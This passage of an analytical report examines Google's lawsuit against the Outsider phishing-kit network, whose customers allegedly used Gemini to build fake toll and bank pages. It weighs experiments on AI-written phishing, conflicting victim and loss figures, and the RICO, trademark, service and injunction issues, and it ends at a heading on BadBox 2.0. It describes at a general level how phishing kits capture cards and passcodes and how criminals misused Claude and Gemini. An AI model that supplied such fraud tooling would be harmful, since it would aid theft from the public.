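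The experiment had about 25 people in each group, too few to establish that the AI was exactly as good as the experts. But the gap between generic and personalised emails is too large to attribute to chance. Much of the AI's advantage over the generic emails may have come from personalisation, which human experts could also do, but more slowly and at a higher price. The experiment therefore suggests that AI makes personalised phishing cheap.

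An earlier test by IBM's security team supports the same conclusion. In 2023 the team had ChatGPT write a phishing email in about five minutes, while its human specialists took about 16 hours to write theirs. The two emails went to employees of a healthcare company, where 14% clicked on the human version and 11% on the AI's. Newer models would probably do better than those in either experiment.

Neither result applies easily to Outsider, because its customers allegedly used AI for web pages, while the researchers tested emails. The toll texts were also not personalised in this way, since the scam depends on reaching a huge number of people with a story that fits some of them. People also don't lose money just by clicking, because they still have to type in a card number and usually a passcode. A more relevant experiment would compare how many people enter card details on an AI-written page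 with how many do so on one of the kit's templates. The difference might be small, since a good template already looks like the real site.

### What the official figures count

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it linked to AI, with reported losses of $893 million. That was about 4% of total cybercrime losses, which The Decoder puts at roughly $21 billion. The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, which seems high for one stolen card and more typical of schemes such as fake investments, where a victim sends large sums over weeks or months. A few very large losses could also have raised the average.

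The FBI's count depends on somebody noticing that AI was involved. A person who hears a cloned voice or watches a fake video may realise it later and tell the FBI, but a driver who pays a fake toll can't know whether Gemini or a programmer wrote the page. The count therefore probably misses most fraud of the kind Google alleged. It could also include some cases in which the victim wrongly blamed AI, but it more likely understates how much AI contributes to phishing.

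The FBI's $1.9 billion estimate for Outsider includes the victims of everyone who used an ordinary template, so it would be wrong to count the full amount as losses from AI.

According to Baird Holm, Google's complaint alleges that phishing attacks using AI have increased fourteenfold and now make up the majority of phishing attacks. Baird Holm's footnote traces these claims to a 2026 report by Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training to companies and so benefits when they worry about phishing. Its customers' employees also deal mostly with work email, which may differ from texts sent to the public. It is often difficult to tell from a finished message whether AI wrote it.

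The Hoxhunt and FBI figures don't necessarily conflict, because Hoxhunt's concern attacks and the FBI's concern reported losses. AI might now write most phishing emails but account for a small share of the money lost, particularly if it mainly replaces templates that worked nearly as well.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also described someone who sold ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay) and seemed unable to build it without Claude's help. OpenAI gave a more reassuring account in October 2025. It wrote that criminals were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

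These reports show what misuse is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. A company can report only the misuse it has caught, and requests for innocent-looking web pages are among the hardest to catch. OpenAI's ratio has the same weakness, because people who ask whether a message is a scam state their purpose openly and are easier to count than scammers.

### How much AI added to the trade

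One reading of the case is that AI lets many more people commit fraud. Group-IB has called AI the "fifth wave" of cybercrime, and the ransomware seller Anthropic described used it to do work he or she could not otherwise have done. On this reading, a beginner can now imitate any organisation in any language without waiting for a phishing-kit developer to choose the target. Small organisations would no longer be protected by being too obscure for developers to make templates of their sites. That would be a real change, and Darcula's page generator nearly makes it possible.

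The other reading is that AI is a small addition to a trade that had already solved its technical problems. Group-IB's *the use of phishing kits surges by 25% in 2022* counted 3,677 unique kits that year, and ChatGPT came out only near the end of it. Group-IB's *Send to saved messages*, an older report, describes criminals who automated phishing through Telegram bots and sold it as a service, with kits that imitated more than 260 brands. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality*, an early study of criminals' use of ChatGPT, concluded that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground as it had other industries. Much has changed since then, but chatbots don't explain the earlier growth of phishing kits.

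For Outsider, the second reading fits the evidence better. The kit had already removed the need to program, so its customers did not need AI to commit fraud. They were more likely to run short of phone numbers or of time at the control panel, and a better supply of web pages does little to relieve either shortage.

AI would matter more if it took over those other jobs. If an AI system watched the control panel and asked each victim for the right passcode at the right moment, the number of victims would no longer be limited by how many a human operator could handle. Google did not allege that Outsider could do this with AI.

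The judgement could also change if Google disclosed more about Gemini's role. If a few dozen accounts had made one page each, that would confirm that the tutorials were a sideline. If thousands of accounts had made pages impersonating banks and agencies outside the template library, that would suggest that AI had let the network reach victims it otherwise could not have.

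## How many victims, and how much money

Nobody has published a count of the fake sites that Outsider's customers made with Gemini, but Google, the FBI and two teams of security researchers have published figures for Outsider as a whole. These figures differ most on money, and Expert Insights' *Google And FBI Disrupt China-Based Phishing Service Behind A Million Scam URLs* (2026) noted that the FBI's loss figure is far higher than Google's. The other figures are hard to compare because they use different units and cover different periods.

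| Source | Unit | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, blog post | Fake websites | 9,000 | Not given |
| Google, blog post | URLs | Over 1 million | Not given |
| Google's complaint, quoted by Baird Holm | URLs | Over 1.59 million | 14 November 2025 to 14 April 2026 |
| Google, blog post | Texts sent to Android users | 2.5 million | Two weeks in May 2026 |
| Google, blog post | Texts that Android users reported | 55,000 | The same two weeks |
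| Google, blog post | People who lost money | "Hundreds of thousands" | Not given |
| Google, blog post | Losses | "In the millions" | Not given |
| FBI, via Expert Insights | Stolen cards | About 3.87 million | Since July 2023 |
| FBI, via CyberScoop | Losses | $1.9 billion | Since July 2023 |
| Group-IB | Phishing pages | Over 100,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Group-IB | Domains | Over 10,000 | Before the June 2026 seizures; no start date |
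| Tapetum Labs, via ThreatCluster | Victims' IP addresses | 123,638, on 1,017 domains | Five months |

### Websites, URLs and pages

A domain is a registered web name, a URL is one full web address, and a page is the document a visitor sees there. Anyone who registers one domain can create thousands of URLs on it for free.

Google detected more than 1.59 million Outsider URLs in five months, or about 10,500 a day. If they all belonged to the 9,000 websites in the blog post, that is an average of about 177 per site. The number of new URLs is not a reliable measure of the number of new scams, because scammers have good reason to keep changing their links: a filter that has blocked one URL may not recognise the next.

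The Next Web's *Google sues Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to build phishing sites* refers to "1 million fraudulent domains", but Google had written URLs. Going by Group-IB's count of domains, this makes the network look about a hundred times larger than it was. Registering a million domains would also have been expensive, since scammers have to pay for each one.

Group-IB's figure of 100,000 is a different measure again because it counts pages. Each Outsider template is a series of pages, so one fake toll site can account for many of them. Dividing Group-IB's pages by its domains gives about ten each, roughly what one would expect if most domains carried a single fake site. But the two counts may not cover the same months, and Group-IB uses the terms a little loosely, calling the 700 or so items it found after the seizures "pages" in one place and "domains" in another.

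Google's count of 9,000 websites and Group-IB's count of 10,000 domains are probably the closest the table comes to independent confirmation. Google doesn't define "website", but if most of the sites it counted had their own domain, the two companies found networks of similar size. Both may have missed some sites because, according to Group-IB, Outsider tries to block the automated scanners that security companies use to find fake pages.

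In its subheading, SecurityWeek mistakenly combines Google's count of sites with the FBI's count of cards, reporting that more than 9,000 sites stole nearly 4 million cards. That would be about 430 cards per site. For LabHost, another phishing service, the U.S. Department of Justice reported more than 40,000 fake websites and nearly 500,000 stolen cards, or about 12 per site. Outsider's sites may have been better at stealing cards, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to believe. More likely, Google's count leaves out many of the sites that had operated since 2023.

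### The texts and the people who reported them

Google's figures for texts cover only two weeks. In that time the senders aimed 2.5 million texts at Android users, or about 180,000 a day, and users reported 55,000 of them, or one in 45. Expert Insights correctly treats the 55,000 as part of the 2.5 million. Treating it as the total number of texts sent would greatly understate the size of the campaign.

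The number of reports doesn't measure the number of victims either, because people who report a text as spam have usually recognised it as a scam, while those who believe it go on to the fake site. The reporting rate is also uncertain, because Google doesn't say how many of the 2.5 million texts reached an inbox. If its filters caught half of them, recipients reported about one in 23 of the rest.

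Google also left out iPhones, presumably because it cannot see the messages that arrive on them. The text that Group-IB's team received in Singapore included instructions for iPhone owners, so the senders were targeting them too. The total number of texts in those two weeks was therefore higher than 2.5 million, perhaps much higher.

### Visitors, cards and victims

Tapetum Labs found part of Outsider's back end leaking data, which gave a closer measure of the victims than Google's message counts could. ThreatCluster's machine-written summary gives 123,638 "victim IPs", or about 122 per domain. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so the number of people could be higher or lower. A family sharing one Wi-Fi network normally has a single public address, and a mobile carrier may put many customers behind the same one, but somebody who opens a link on the train and again at home will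 probably appear as two addresses.

A larger problem is that the "victims" may include people who opened the link, saw that it was fake and left, because Outsider's pages look up a visitor's IP address and country automatically, according to Group-IB. The leak also included payment statuses, which might have let Tapetum Labs separate those visitors from people who entered a card, but it is unclear from the summary whether it did so. If all of Group-IB's 10,000 domains had attracted visitors at the same rate as the leaking ones, the total would be about 1.2 million addresses, but nobody knows whether the leaking domains were typical.

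The FBI's figure of 3.87 million is a count of cards. Press reports round it to between 3.8 million and "nearly 4 million". CyberScoop writes that the authorities traced Outsider's phishing domains to the cards. That could mean investigators found a list on a server, or that banks matched stolen cards to the fake sites. The Justice Department was clearer about LabHost, saying that the cards it counted had been stored on LabHost's own infrastructure.

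If the FBI did find a list, it would probably contain fewer invalid entries than one might expect. Group-IB found that Outsider's card form checks the number's length, its opening digits and the expiry date, and that the kit can reject some of the test cards that researchers use. But these checks cannot establish that a card is active, and someone determined could still get an invented number through. The kit also shows a fake rejection that prompts people to enter another card, so one person can account for two or more cards.

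Even so, the number of cards is hard to reconcile with the number of victims. Google and the FBI's Brett Leatherman both referred to "hundreds of thousands of victims". Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites* gives "over 100,000", which is compatible but lower. If there were 900,000 victims, near the top of what "hundreds of thousands" can mean, each would have given away more than four cards on average. With 300,000 victims, the average would be nearly 13.

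Few people would type in that many cards to pay one toll. The most likely explanation is that most of the 3.87 million cards belonged to people whom neither Google nor the FBI counts as defrauded. Their banks may have blocked the charges, or the thieves may never have tried to use the cards, which would fit the limit on how many passcodes an operator could handle.

The number of texts is another reason for caution. Spread evenly over three years, 3.87 million cards is about 110,000 a month. At May's rate, Android users would have received about 5.4 million texts a month, so the thieves would have collected one card for every 49 texts. That is a remarkable success rate for messages sent to strangers, many of whom have no toll to pay. Counting texts to iPhones would lower the rate, and the senders may have sent more texts in other months. The card total might also include duplicates. The published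 figures are not enough to choose between these explanations.

### Millions or $1.9 billion

Google estimated losses "in the millions" in its blog post, but its complaint does not estimate how much money was lost to the texts, according to the trade publication Insurance Journal. Google was not in a good position to measure this, because it can see messages, links and its own users' reports but generally cannot see how stolen cards are used afterwards.

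The estimate also looks low beside Google's count of victims. If 200,000 people lost $9 million, the average loss was $45. That might be believable if the scammers had collected only the fake tolls. It is much too low if they loaded victims' cards onto phones and bought things with them, as Google and others say such scammers do. Google may have included only losses it could document, or only money that customers never got back. It may also have kept its wording vague to be safe.

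The FBI's $1.9 billion figure has a different problem, which is that it may come from a sentencing rule rather than from measured losses. The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges consult when they punish fraud, have long set a minimum loss of $500 for each stolen card, even if the thief spent less. At $500 each, 3.87 million cards come to $1.935 billion, which rounds to $1.9 billion.

In their accounts of the announcement, CyberScoop, SecurityWeek and Expert Insights all call the FBI's total an estimate, but none explains how the bureau reached it. The bureau may have multiplied the number of cards by $500, though this is an inference. The match is close, and American fraud investigators know the $500 figure well, but the average fraud on a stolen card could also happen to be about that much. If fewer than a million people really lost $1.9 billion, they lost more than $1,900 each on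 average.

The $500 minimum is meant to help judges set sentences when the real loss is hard to prove, but it can differ greatly from the actual loss. In *United States v. Riccardi*, a postal worker stole 1,505 gift cards worth about $47,000. The trial judge applied the minimum to each card and got $752,500, sixteen times as much. A federal appeals court threw out the sentence in 2021 because the $500 rule appeared only in the commentary to the sentencing guidelines and went beyond the ordinary meaning of "loss".

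If the FBI used the same method, its $1.9 billion was calculated from the 3.87 million cards and is not separate evidence of how much money was stolen. The real loss could then be much lower. For example, if the thieves managed to use one card in ten and took $500 from each, they would have defrauded about 387,000 cardholders of about $190 million. Those assumptions are invented, but the result is consistent with "hundreds of thousands of victims", which is hard to reconcile with the FBI's total unless each person lost a large amount.

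The real loss could also be higher than a calculation based on cards, because Outsider's customers allegedly stole brokerage logins too, and a victim can lose far more than $500 from a single emptied or manipulated account. Based on the public figures, losses probably ran well beyond a few million dollars, but nobody has shown that they reached $1.9 billion.

### Who pays when a thief uses the card

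Drivers who enter their card number on a fake toll page often don't bear the final loss. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and card companies commonly waive even that. Debit cards have weaker protection, which depends partly on how quickly the customer tells the bank. Debit card fraud also takes money straight from the customer's account, so rent or a bill may go unpaid while the bank investigates.

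After a refund, either the bank or the shop bears the cost. When a thief types a stolen card number into an online shop, the shop usually loses the money, and often the goods too. The bank that issued the card usually bears the loss if the thief pays with a phone in a physical shop, or if the bank used a passcode to approve an online purchase. If Outsider's customers used captured passcodes the way other thieves in the trade do, banks probably paid for more of the fraud than shops did.

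These rules are mostly American, but the FBI counted victims in 55 countries. Elsewhere, a bank may refuse a refund by arguing that the customer was careless with a code. Brokerage customers can also find it harder to argue for a refund, because a ramp-and-dump scheme leaves no obvious missing payment.

Refunds could explain part of the gap between Google's total and the FBI's. One total might count only the money cardholders never got back, while the other counts everything charged to their cards, including what banks and shops paid. But refunds would have to cover almost all of the $1.9 billion to leave only a few million dollars, and neither Google nor the FBI has described its figure this way.

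### Records that could settle the sum

The FBI used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information on the service's customers. If it also has the list of stolen cards, much of the work of counting victims and losses would be fairly simple. Investigators could remove the duplicates and ask the issuing banks which of the remaining cards were real and active. The banks could then add up the charges that cardholders disputed after the date of the theft, and separate the payments that went through from those they had blocked.

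A random sample of several thousand of the 3.87 million cards would give a reasonable estimate of the average loss, provided it included enough cards from different countries and years. It would also show how many cards the thieves never used, which affects the total more than the exact amount they took from each of the others.

Some charges would still be hard to attribute to Outsider, because a bank sees only the fraudulent payment, and thieves may have stolen the same card through another phishing kit or bought its details after a data breach. Investigators could reduce this problem by counting only fraud in the hours after a victim visited an Outsider page, but they would miss cards stored and sold later. Brokerage losses would need a separate count, based on brokers' records of trades that customers say they never made.

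## The legal claims against unnamed defendants

FindLaw, a legal information site, and *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026) both list claims under RICO and the Lanham Act. Neither law lets Google sue on behalf of the drivers, banks and shops that lost money.

### Racketeering

Congress passed RICO with the Mafia in mind, but a private plaintiff can use it even if nobody has been convicted of a crime. Google only has to prove that its claims are more likely true than not, which is much easier than proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

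Google must first show that there was an enterprise, which can be an informal group. In *Boyle v. United States* (2009), a case about a loose crew of bank burglars, the Supreme Court held that such a group needs a common purpose, relationships among its members and enough time to pursue that purpose. It doesn't need a boss, a name or rules.

The developers of Outsider and their regular suppliers would probably meet that test if Google's account is right. Ordinary subscribers are a harder case, because courts have often refused to find an enterprise where many customers deal with one supplier but have no connection to each other. Two people who each rented the kit may never have communicated. Google's best response is probably to point to the Telegram groups, where buyers allegedly met spammers and data brokers. According to BizPac Review (2026), the complaint describes defendants who "built,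 maintained, and use" the software, which puts makers and customers in the same group.

The Supreme Court held in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993) that a defendant under RICO's main provision must have had some part in directing the enterprise's affairs, so belonging to the group is not enough. Whoever wrote the updates and ran the sales bot would meet that test, but someone who paid $88, texted drivers for a week and left might not.

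RICO's conspiracy provision can reach such people because it covers anyone who agreed to further the scheme, even if they did not run it or commit the crimes themselves. Google used both provisions in 2025 against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected devices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025). To use the conspiracy provision against an Outsider subscriber, Google would still need evidence that the subscriber understood the general plan, which should not be difficult to show for someone who rented a library of fake government websites.

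The crimes must also form a pattern, with at least two related crimes within ten years and a threat of more. The main crime is wire fraud, which means using electronic communications across state or national borders to get money by lying. A single fake toll text could be enough for one count. Outsider was still operating when Google sued, so the threat of more crimes was obvious. Google's difficulty is connecting particular texts to particular defendants.

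The RICO claim doesn't fail just because the fraud deceived drivers rather than Google. The Supreme Court decided in *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity* (2008) that a RICO plaintiff can sue over a fraud committed against someone else. But Google must show that the fraud injured its own business or property fairly directly. This looks like the weakest part of the case, or at least the part a good defence lawyer would attack first, because a driver who loses $500 is a more direct victim than a company whose logo was on the page.

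Google (2021) listed such injuries in its complaint against Glupteba, another network of infected computers. It said the defendants had interfered with its relationships with users, harmed its reputation, reduced the value of its trademarks and forced it to spend heavily on countermeasures. The spending is the easiest to quantify, though a defendant could reply that Google would employ fraud investigators anyway. Brittain reported that Google also accused the Outsider defendants of abusing Google Cloud and Google Drive. This injury is more direct because Google owns those services. It also helps that Google is an American company, because private RICO plaintiffs have had to prove an injury inside the United States since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016).

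A plaintiff who wins under RICO receives three times its proven damages, plus legal fees. If Google proved that Outsider had cost it $2 million, it would be entitled to $6 million. It could not claim triple the FBI's $1.9 billion figure, because Google did not lose that money. Drivers would not get a share of any award.

Google may care less about money than about an order to stop, so the choice of court could be important. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private RICO plaintiff can get an injunction. The court covering New York allowed it in *Chevron v. Donziger* (2016), while the court covering California, where Google has its headquarters, had ruled the other way in 1986. Google's lawyers surely knew about the difference, but Outsider's imitations of New York agencies gave them a good reason to sue in Manhattan anyway.

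### Trademarks

The Lanham Act protects names and logos that customers use to identify who is behind a product. To prove trademark infringement, Google must show that it owns a valid mark and that the defendants used it in a way likely to confuse people. A fake Google or YouTube login page is a clear example, because its purpose is to confuse people.

Google's logo can also appear as a smaller part of a page that imitates somebody else. In its earlier suit over Lighthouse, Google argued that visitors may take its logo as a sign that a site is safe, according to heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel*. KrebsOnSecurity reported that at least a quarter of Lighthouse's templates carried Google's logos. There is no comparable public figure for Outsider's 290 or so templates. That share matters because Google can't enforce other people's trademarks. A fake E-ZPass page with no Google branding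 might infringe the rights of New York or the toll agencies, but it would not infringe Google's.

The subscriber publishes the page, but a developer can still be liable for supplying the template, because courts hold someone who keeps supplying a product to a known infringer responsible for the infringement. Google has little need for that rule if the developers put the logo into the template themselves.

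The Act also covers unfair competition, which doesn't require the two sides to be competitors. The claim is that the defendants falsely suggested that Google was connected with them or had approved what they did, and it can cover unregistered marks as well as registered ones. Against Outsider, it would rest on much the same evidence as the infringement claim, namely pages presented as Google's or carrying its branding.

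False advertising is a separate claim that covers lies in commercial promotion about the nature or quality of goods, services or commercial activities. The plaintiff must have lost sales or reputation as a result. Hoodline's *Google Slaps Outsider Gemini Scam Ring With Massive Phishing Lawsuit* (2026) lists it among Google's claims. One could call a text about expiring reward points an advertisement, but Google would have to explain how the lie cost it business. A scam page that claims Google's backing fits better. The claim probably adds little in practice, because any page that supports it is likely to be an infringement too.

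Trademark law gives Google a large advantage in seeking an early injunction. A plaintiff normally has to prove that, without one, it will suffer harm that money cannot repair later. Since 2020, judges in trademark cases have had to presume such harm once the plaintiff shows that it will probably win, unless the defendant proves otherwise, which defendants who don't appear in court won't do. The RICO claim has no such presumption, but it covers the spammers, the data brokers and the pages without Google's logo.

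Both statutes have geographical limits. The Supreme Court held in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) that the Lanham Act's infringement provisions apply only to uses of a mark in American commerce. A claim over a Google logo on a page aimed at a driver in Singapore would probably belong in Singapore's courts, even if the same subscriber also texted people in New York.

### Misuse of Gemini is not a claim in itself

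Reports differ on what else Google pleaded. Hoodline adds wire fraud and copyright infringement. Torres (2026), in *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Network That Weaponized Gemini*, mentions claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and for breach of Google's terms of service, but none under RICO or trademark law.

FindLaw and Swift are more likely to be right, because their lists agree with each other and with Brittain, who mentions a cybercrime ring and misused trademarks but no hacking or contract claim. The wire fraud on Hoodline's list is a crime that only prosecutors can charge, so it enters a civil suit as part of the RICO pattern. Criminal copyright infringement is also on RICO's list of crimes, and Hoodline may have mistaken an item in the pattern for a separate claim.

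Torres's version also makes less legal sense. The same article says nobody broke into Google's systems. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not violate the hacking law's ban on exceeding authorized access merely by using the system for a bad purpose. Someone who opens a Gemini account and asks for a web page is in roughly that position. Google used the hacking law against Glupteba and BadBox 2.0, but those defendants had allegedly taken control of other people's devices.

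A contract claim would be more plausible, because Google's terms forbid fraud. But it would work only against people who had accepted the terms, and the damages for a few improper requests would be small. Google's standard terms also require disputes to be heard in Santa Clara County, California, so a contract claim in Manhattan would have started with an argument over whether the terms allowed Google to file there.

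The misuse of Gemini is very probably a fact in the case and not a separate ground for suing. Swift's headline about a first suit "over abuse of its AI products" describes the subject accurately but could mislead readers about the law. The court does not have to decide whether asking an AI model for a web page is illegal, or what an AI company owes to people its users defraud. A win for Google would therefore be a weak precedent for another AI company whose customers misuse its model, unless those customers also copied its trademarks or formed a racketeering enterprise.

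Google's case doesn't depend on how much Gemini contributed. Even if only a few subscribers had followed the tutorials, the toll texts would still be wire fraud and the copied logos would still infringe. The tutorials are useful to Google mainly as evidence of intent. It is hard to believe that someone who taught customers to make pages for a phishing kit was merely selling website software and didn't know how they used it.

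A court order can still restrict the use of Gemini, even though none of the claims are about AI. A judge who finds that the defendants probably committed fraud may forbid the means of committing it, including means that are legal for everyone else. That would explain how the order of 26 June could include the ban on AI tools that Law360 reported.

### Suing people without names

The number in "Does 1-25" leaves room to add people later and is not a count of those behind Outsider. Google did not know how many people were behind Lighthouse either, according to heise online, and it sued "Does 1-25" in that case too. It used the same number for BadBox 2.0.

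A plaintiff who sues Doe defendants can ask the court for help identifying them. With the judge's permission, Google can subpoena registrars, hosting firms and payment companies for the names, phone numbers and payment details behind an account. Google also has its own records if the defendants used Drive and Cloud, as it alleged. Any of these records may lead to a real person or to a stolen identity, since phishers often have stolen identities.

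Even an unnamed defendant must receive notice of the suit. This is called service, and it is traditionally done by handing over the papers in person. For defendants abroad, federal rules let a judge approve another method, such as email or a message to an online account, as long as no treaty forbids it. A message to the Telegram handle someone uses to sell the kit may be more likely to reach them than a letter.

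The treaty is the Hague Service Convention, which both the United States and China have joined. China does not accept service by post under the treaty and wants foreign papers to go through its own authorities, which can take many months. Defendants in New York cases have used China's position to challenge service by email. *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) describes an appeals court decision that required service by mail in a dispute over infringing "Baby Shark" goods. In February 2026, a Manhattan judge nevertheless accepted electronic service in another of Google's phishing cases.

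The two can be reconciled if the convention does not apply when a defendant's address is unknown. Unlike an online toy shop, which may list an address in Shenzhen, a defendant known only by a Telegram handle has no listed address. The February decision does not bind other judges in Manhattan, but it gave Google a recent and very similar ruling to cite. If investigators found a defendant's street address, Google might have to use the slower method for that person.

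The court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendants. A New York court can have jurisdiction over people in China if they aimed their conduct at New York, but not merely because Americans can open their website. Outsider's templates included imitations of E-ZPass and New York's city government. For claims under federal law, the court can also count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state would have jurisdiction. That would help Google reach a subscriber who texted a few people in each of 20 states, but not one who targeted only Singapore.

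### The orders of June 2026

Google first asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other side if waiting would cause serious harm. The case for secrecy is strong in phishing suits because defendants who knew about the hearing could move their domains and empty their accounts beforehand. Denish says that Judge Victor Marrero granted the order and that it was meant to freeze the group's digital infrastructure. ChatAI reported on 12 June that the order barred the service from operating anywhere in the world.

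An order made without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. For the 12 June order, that meant 26 June. The calendar of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) lists a "show cause" hearing in the case before Marrero at 1 p.m. that day. At such a hearing, the defendants can explain why the judge should not keep the restrictions in place.

Law360 reported that day's order, but its summary did not specify the type. It was almost certainly a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case and is the usual next step when a restraining order is about to expire. To get one, Google must show that it will probably win, or at least that it has raised serious questions and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendants would from an injunction. This is easier to show when, as here, nobody is arguing for the defence.

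Defendants who disobey the order can be held in contempt of court and fined or even jailed, but people in China who have ignored American criminal law for three years are unlikely to worry about that. The order is more useful for showing to companies in the United States. The part about AI may work the same way. Google could already close Gemini accounts without a court order, but an order might persuade a rival AI company to look into accounts that Google suspects.

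### From the courtroom to a registrar

Suppose a subscriber has registered a misspelling of E-ZPass's web address through an American registrar, a company that sells domain names. Google's lawyers send the registrar the court order with a list of domains. The registrar locks the name so the subscriber can't move it to another company, and stops it from pointing to the server. A driver who taps the link in the text message then gets an error message. If the order requires it, the registrar also keeps the customer's email address, payment details and login records, which might help Google identify one of the Doe defendants.

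The subscriber has taken no part in the proceedings and may learn of the lawsuit only when the page stops working. A court can enforce an order against people it cannot find because visitors still reach the page through companies that it can find.

Judges have not agreed on whether an injunction can bind a registrar that is not a defendant. Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the defendants, their agents, and others who receive notice of it and are "in active concert or participation" with them. A registrar that has sold millions of names might reasonably object that it is not acting in concert with the defendants. Google could reply that this objection fails once the registrar knows about the fraud and keeps the name working anyway.

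Google has faced this argument itself, in an Oregon case about copyright-circumventing technology. The plaintiff asked the judge to bind Google, Cloudflare and the registrar Porkbun, although it was suing none of them. The court's *Opinion and Order* granted the plaintiff's overall motion only in part. Most registrars have little reason to resist an order against a phishing page, though. Their own terms usually allow them to suspend one, and since 2024 their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, have required them to act on good evidence of phishing. A court order mainly makes this faster and helps them justify their action if the customer complains.

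A U.S. court order can sometimes get a domain name disabled even when its registrar is in China. Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the master list of names ending in .com and can disable any of them. Names ending in .cn are controlled by a Chinese registry, which an American judge has no practical way to compel.

Outsider's servers are harder to shut down by court order than its domain names. ThreatCluster's summary placed some of the servers with Tencent, behind Cloudflare. An order could lead Cloudflare, an American company, to stop passing traffic to a fake site, but the files would still be on the server, and the subscriber could connect them to a new domain the same day. Only the host can remove the files, and a host in China could treat a New York order as non-binding. Tencent does business abroad and might well cooperate to protect its reputation, but a small hosting firm with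 no American customers would have less reason to.

The defendants are unlikely to be extradited, because the United States and China have no extradition treaty and Chinese law forbids handing over the country's own citizens. Google's civil suit could not lead to extradition, which requires criminal charges. A defendant who travelled to a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States would be at greater risk, but only if prosecutors had already filed charges.

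### If nobody answers

Defendants normally have 21 days to respond after being served. People accused of running a phishing network rarely respond, since hiring a lawyer would mean revealing who they are. If no one responds, Google can ask for a default judgment. The judge then treats the factual claims in the complaint as true, except for the amount of damages, and decides whether they establish a violation of the law.

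A default judgment would make the orders permanent without anyone having cross-examined a witness. It would therefore establish very little about disputed facts, such as whether Outsider's suppliers formed one enterprise, and other courts would give it little weight on those points.

A default judgment can still have practical effects. In November 2026, a Manhattan judge ordered WeLib, an online library of pirated books, to pay 13 publishers $19.5 million and told hosts and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. Google could ask for similar orders against Outsider. If the counterfeiting was deliberate, the Lanham Act allows up to $2 million for each counterfeit mark and type of goods or services, without proof of actual losses.

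Google could find it difficult to collect damages. Courts are often reluctant to enter a money judgment against an unidentified defendant, and a bank can't take money from someone known only as "Doe 7". Google would need a name, or an account it could tie to a defendant. If the assets were in China, Google would also have to persuade a Chinese court to recognise the judgment, and that court could refuse to enforce the tripled part of the damages.

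The order of 26 June is the latest confirmed step in the case. It is unclear whether Google had identified any of the 25 defendants, asked for a default judgment or obtained a final ruling by December 2026. If the June order was a preliminary injunction and the case was still open, the order would ordinarily have remained in force.

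## What earlier lawsuits of this kind achieved

Before it sued over Outsider, Google had brought similar cases against two botnets (sets of hijacked devices under one controller) and two phishing kits. In at least three of the four cases, judges granted Google's first requests within weeks. It is much harder to tell whether the orders reduced crime, because hardly anyone published counts of victims or infected devices from before and after the orders.

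### The Glupteba botnet

In December 2021, Google sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, and 15 Doe defendants over the Glupteba botnet. The botnet had infected more than a million computers and other devices, according to Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021). Its operators allegedly stole passwords, used the infected machines to mine cryptocurrency, and rented out the machines' internet connections to criminals who wanted to hide their own. The suit relied on RICO, the Lanham Act, the federal hacking law, a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications, and New York law.

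Judge Denise Cote granted a temporary restraining order on 7 December 2021, and Google worked with other companies to take down the botnet's control servers. Google expected the operators to fight back. Its *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned that the operators had a backup in the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. An infected computer that lost contact with its server could look up a new address there, and no court or company can delete an entry.

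The two Russians hired an American lawyer and defended the case, which is unusual for people in their position. They had missed the first deadline but persuaded Cote to set aside the default, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. They then refused to give testimony or hand over their devices, while demanding information from Google. In September 2022 they offered Google the keys to Bitcoin addresses linked to the botnet. In return they wanted $1 million each, $110,000 for their lawyer and a promise that Google would not report them to the police, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). Google reported the offer to law enforcement as extortion.

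That November, Cote entered a default judgment and a permanent injunction against both men, and ordered them and their lawyer, Igor Litvak, to pay Google's legal fees. Litvak called the sanctions completely wrong and asked the judge to reconsider. Google had dropped its claim for damages months earlier, so the fees were the only money at stake.

Glupteba is the only one of the four cases with a published before-and-after figure. Google reported in *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78% after a year. The figure comes from the plaintiff, and the lawsuit's effect cannot be separated from that of the server takedown. Google also admitted that the operators had resumed work on some non-Google platforms and on internet-connected devices.

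The security firm Nozomi Networks looked at the blockchain instead. It found that a campaign that began in November 2021 stopped after about two months and a bigger one started in June 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *Glupteba Botnet Still Active Despite Google’s Disruption Efforts*. The new campaign used more than a dozen Bitcoin addresses. The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reported that it also had ten times as many hidden control servers as the 2021 campaign. Extra addresses and servers make a botnet harder to shut down but don't show how many computers are infected, so Nozomi's findings don't contradict Google's. The operators probably lost about half a year and most of their machines, then rebuilt with better protection.

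The defendants' own complaints are also some evidence that the preliminary injunction had an effect. They objected to a permanent injunction because, they said, the preliminary one had disrupted their "normal business operations". They had reason to exaggerate, since they claimed the business was legitimate, but they would have had little reason to complain about an order they could ignore completely.

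### BadBox 2.0

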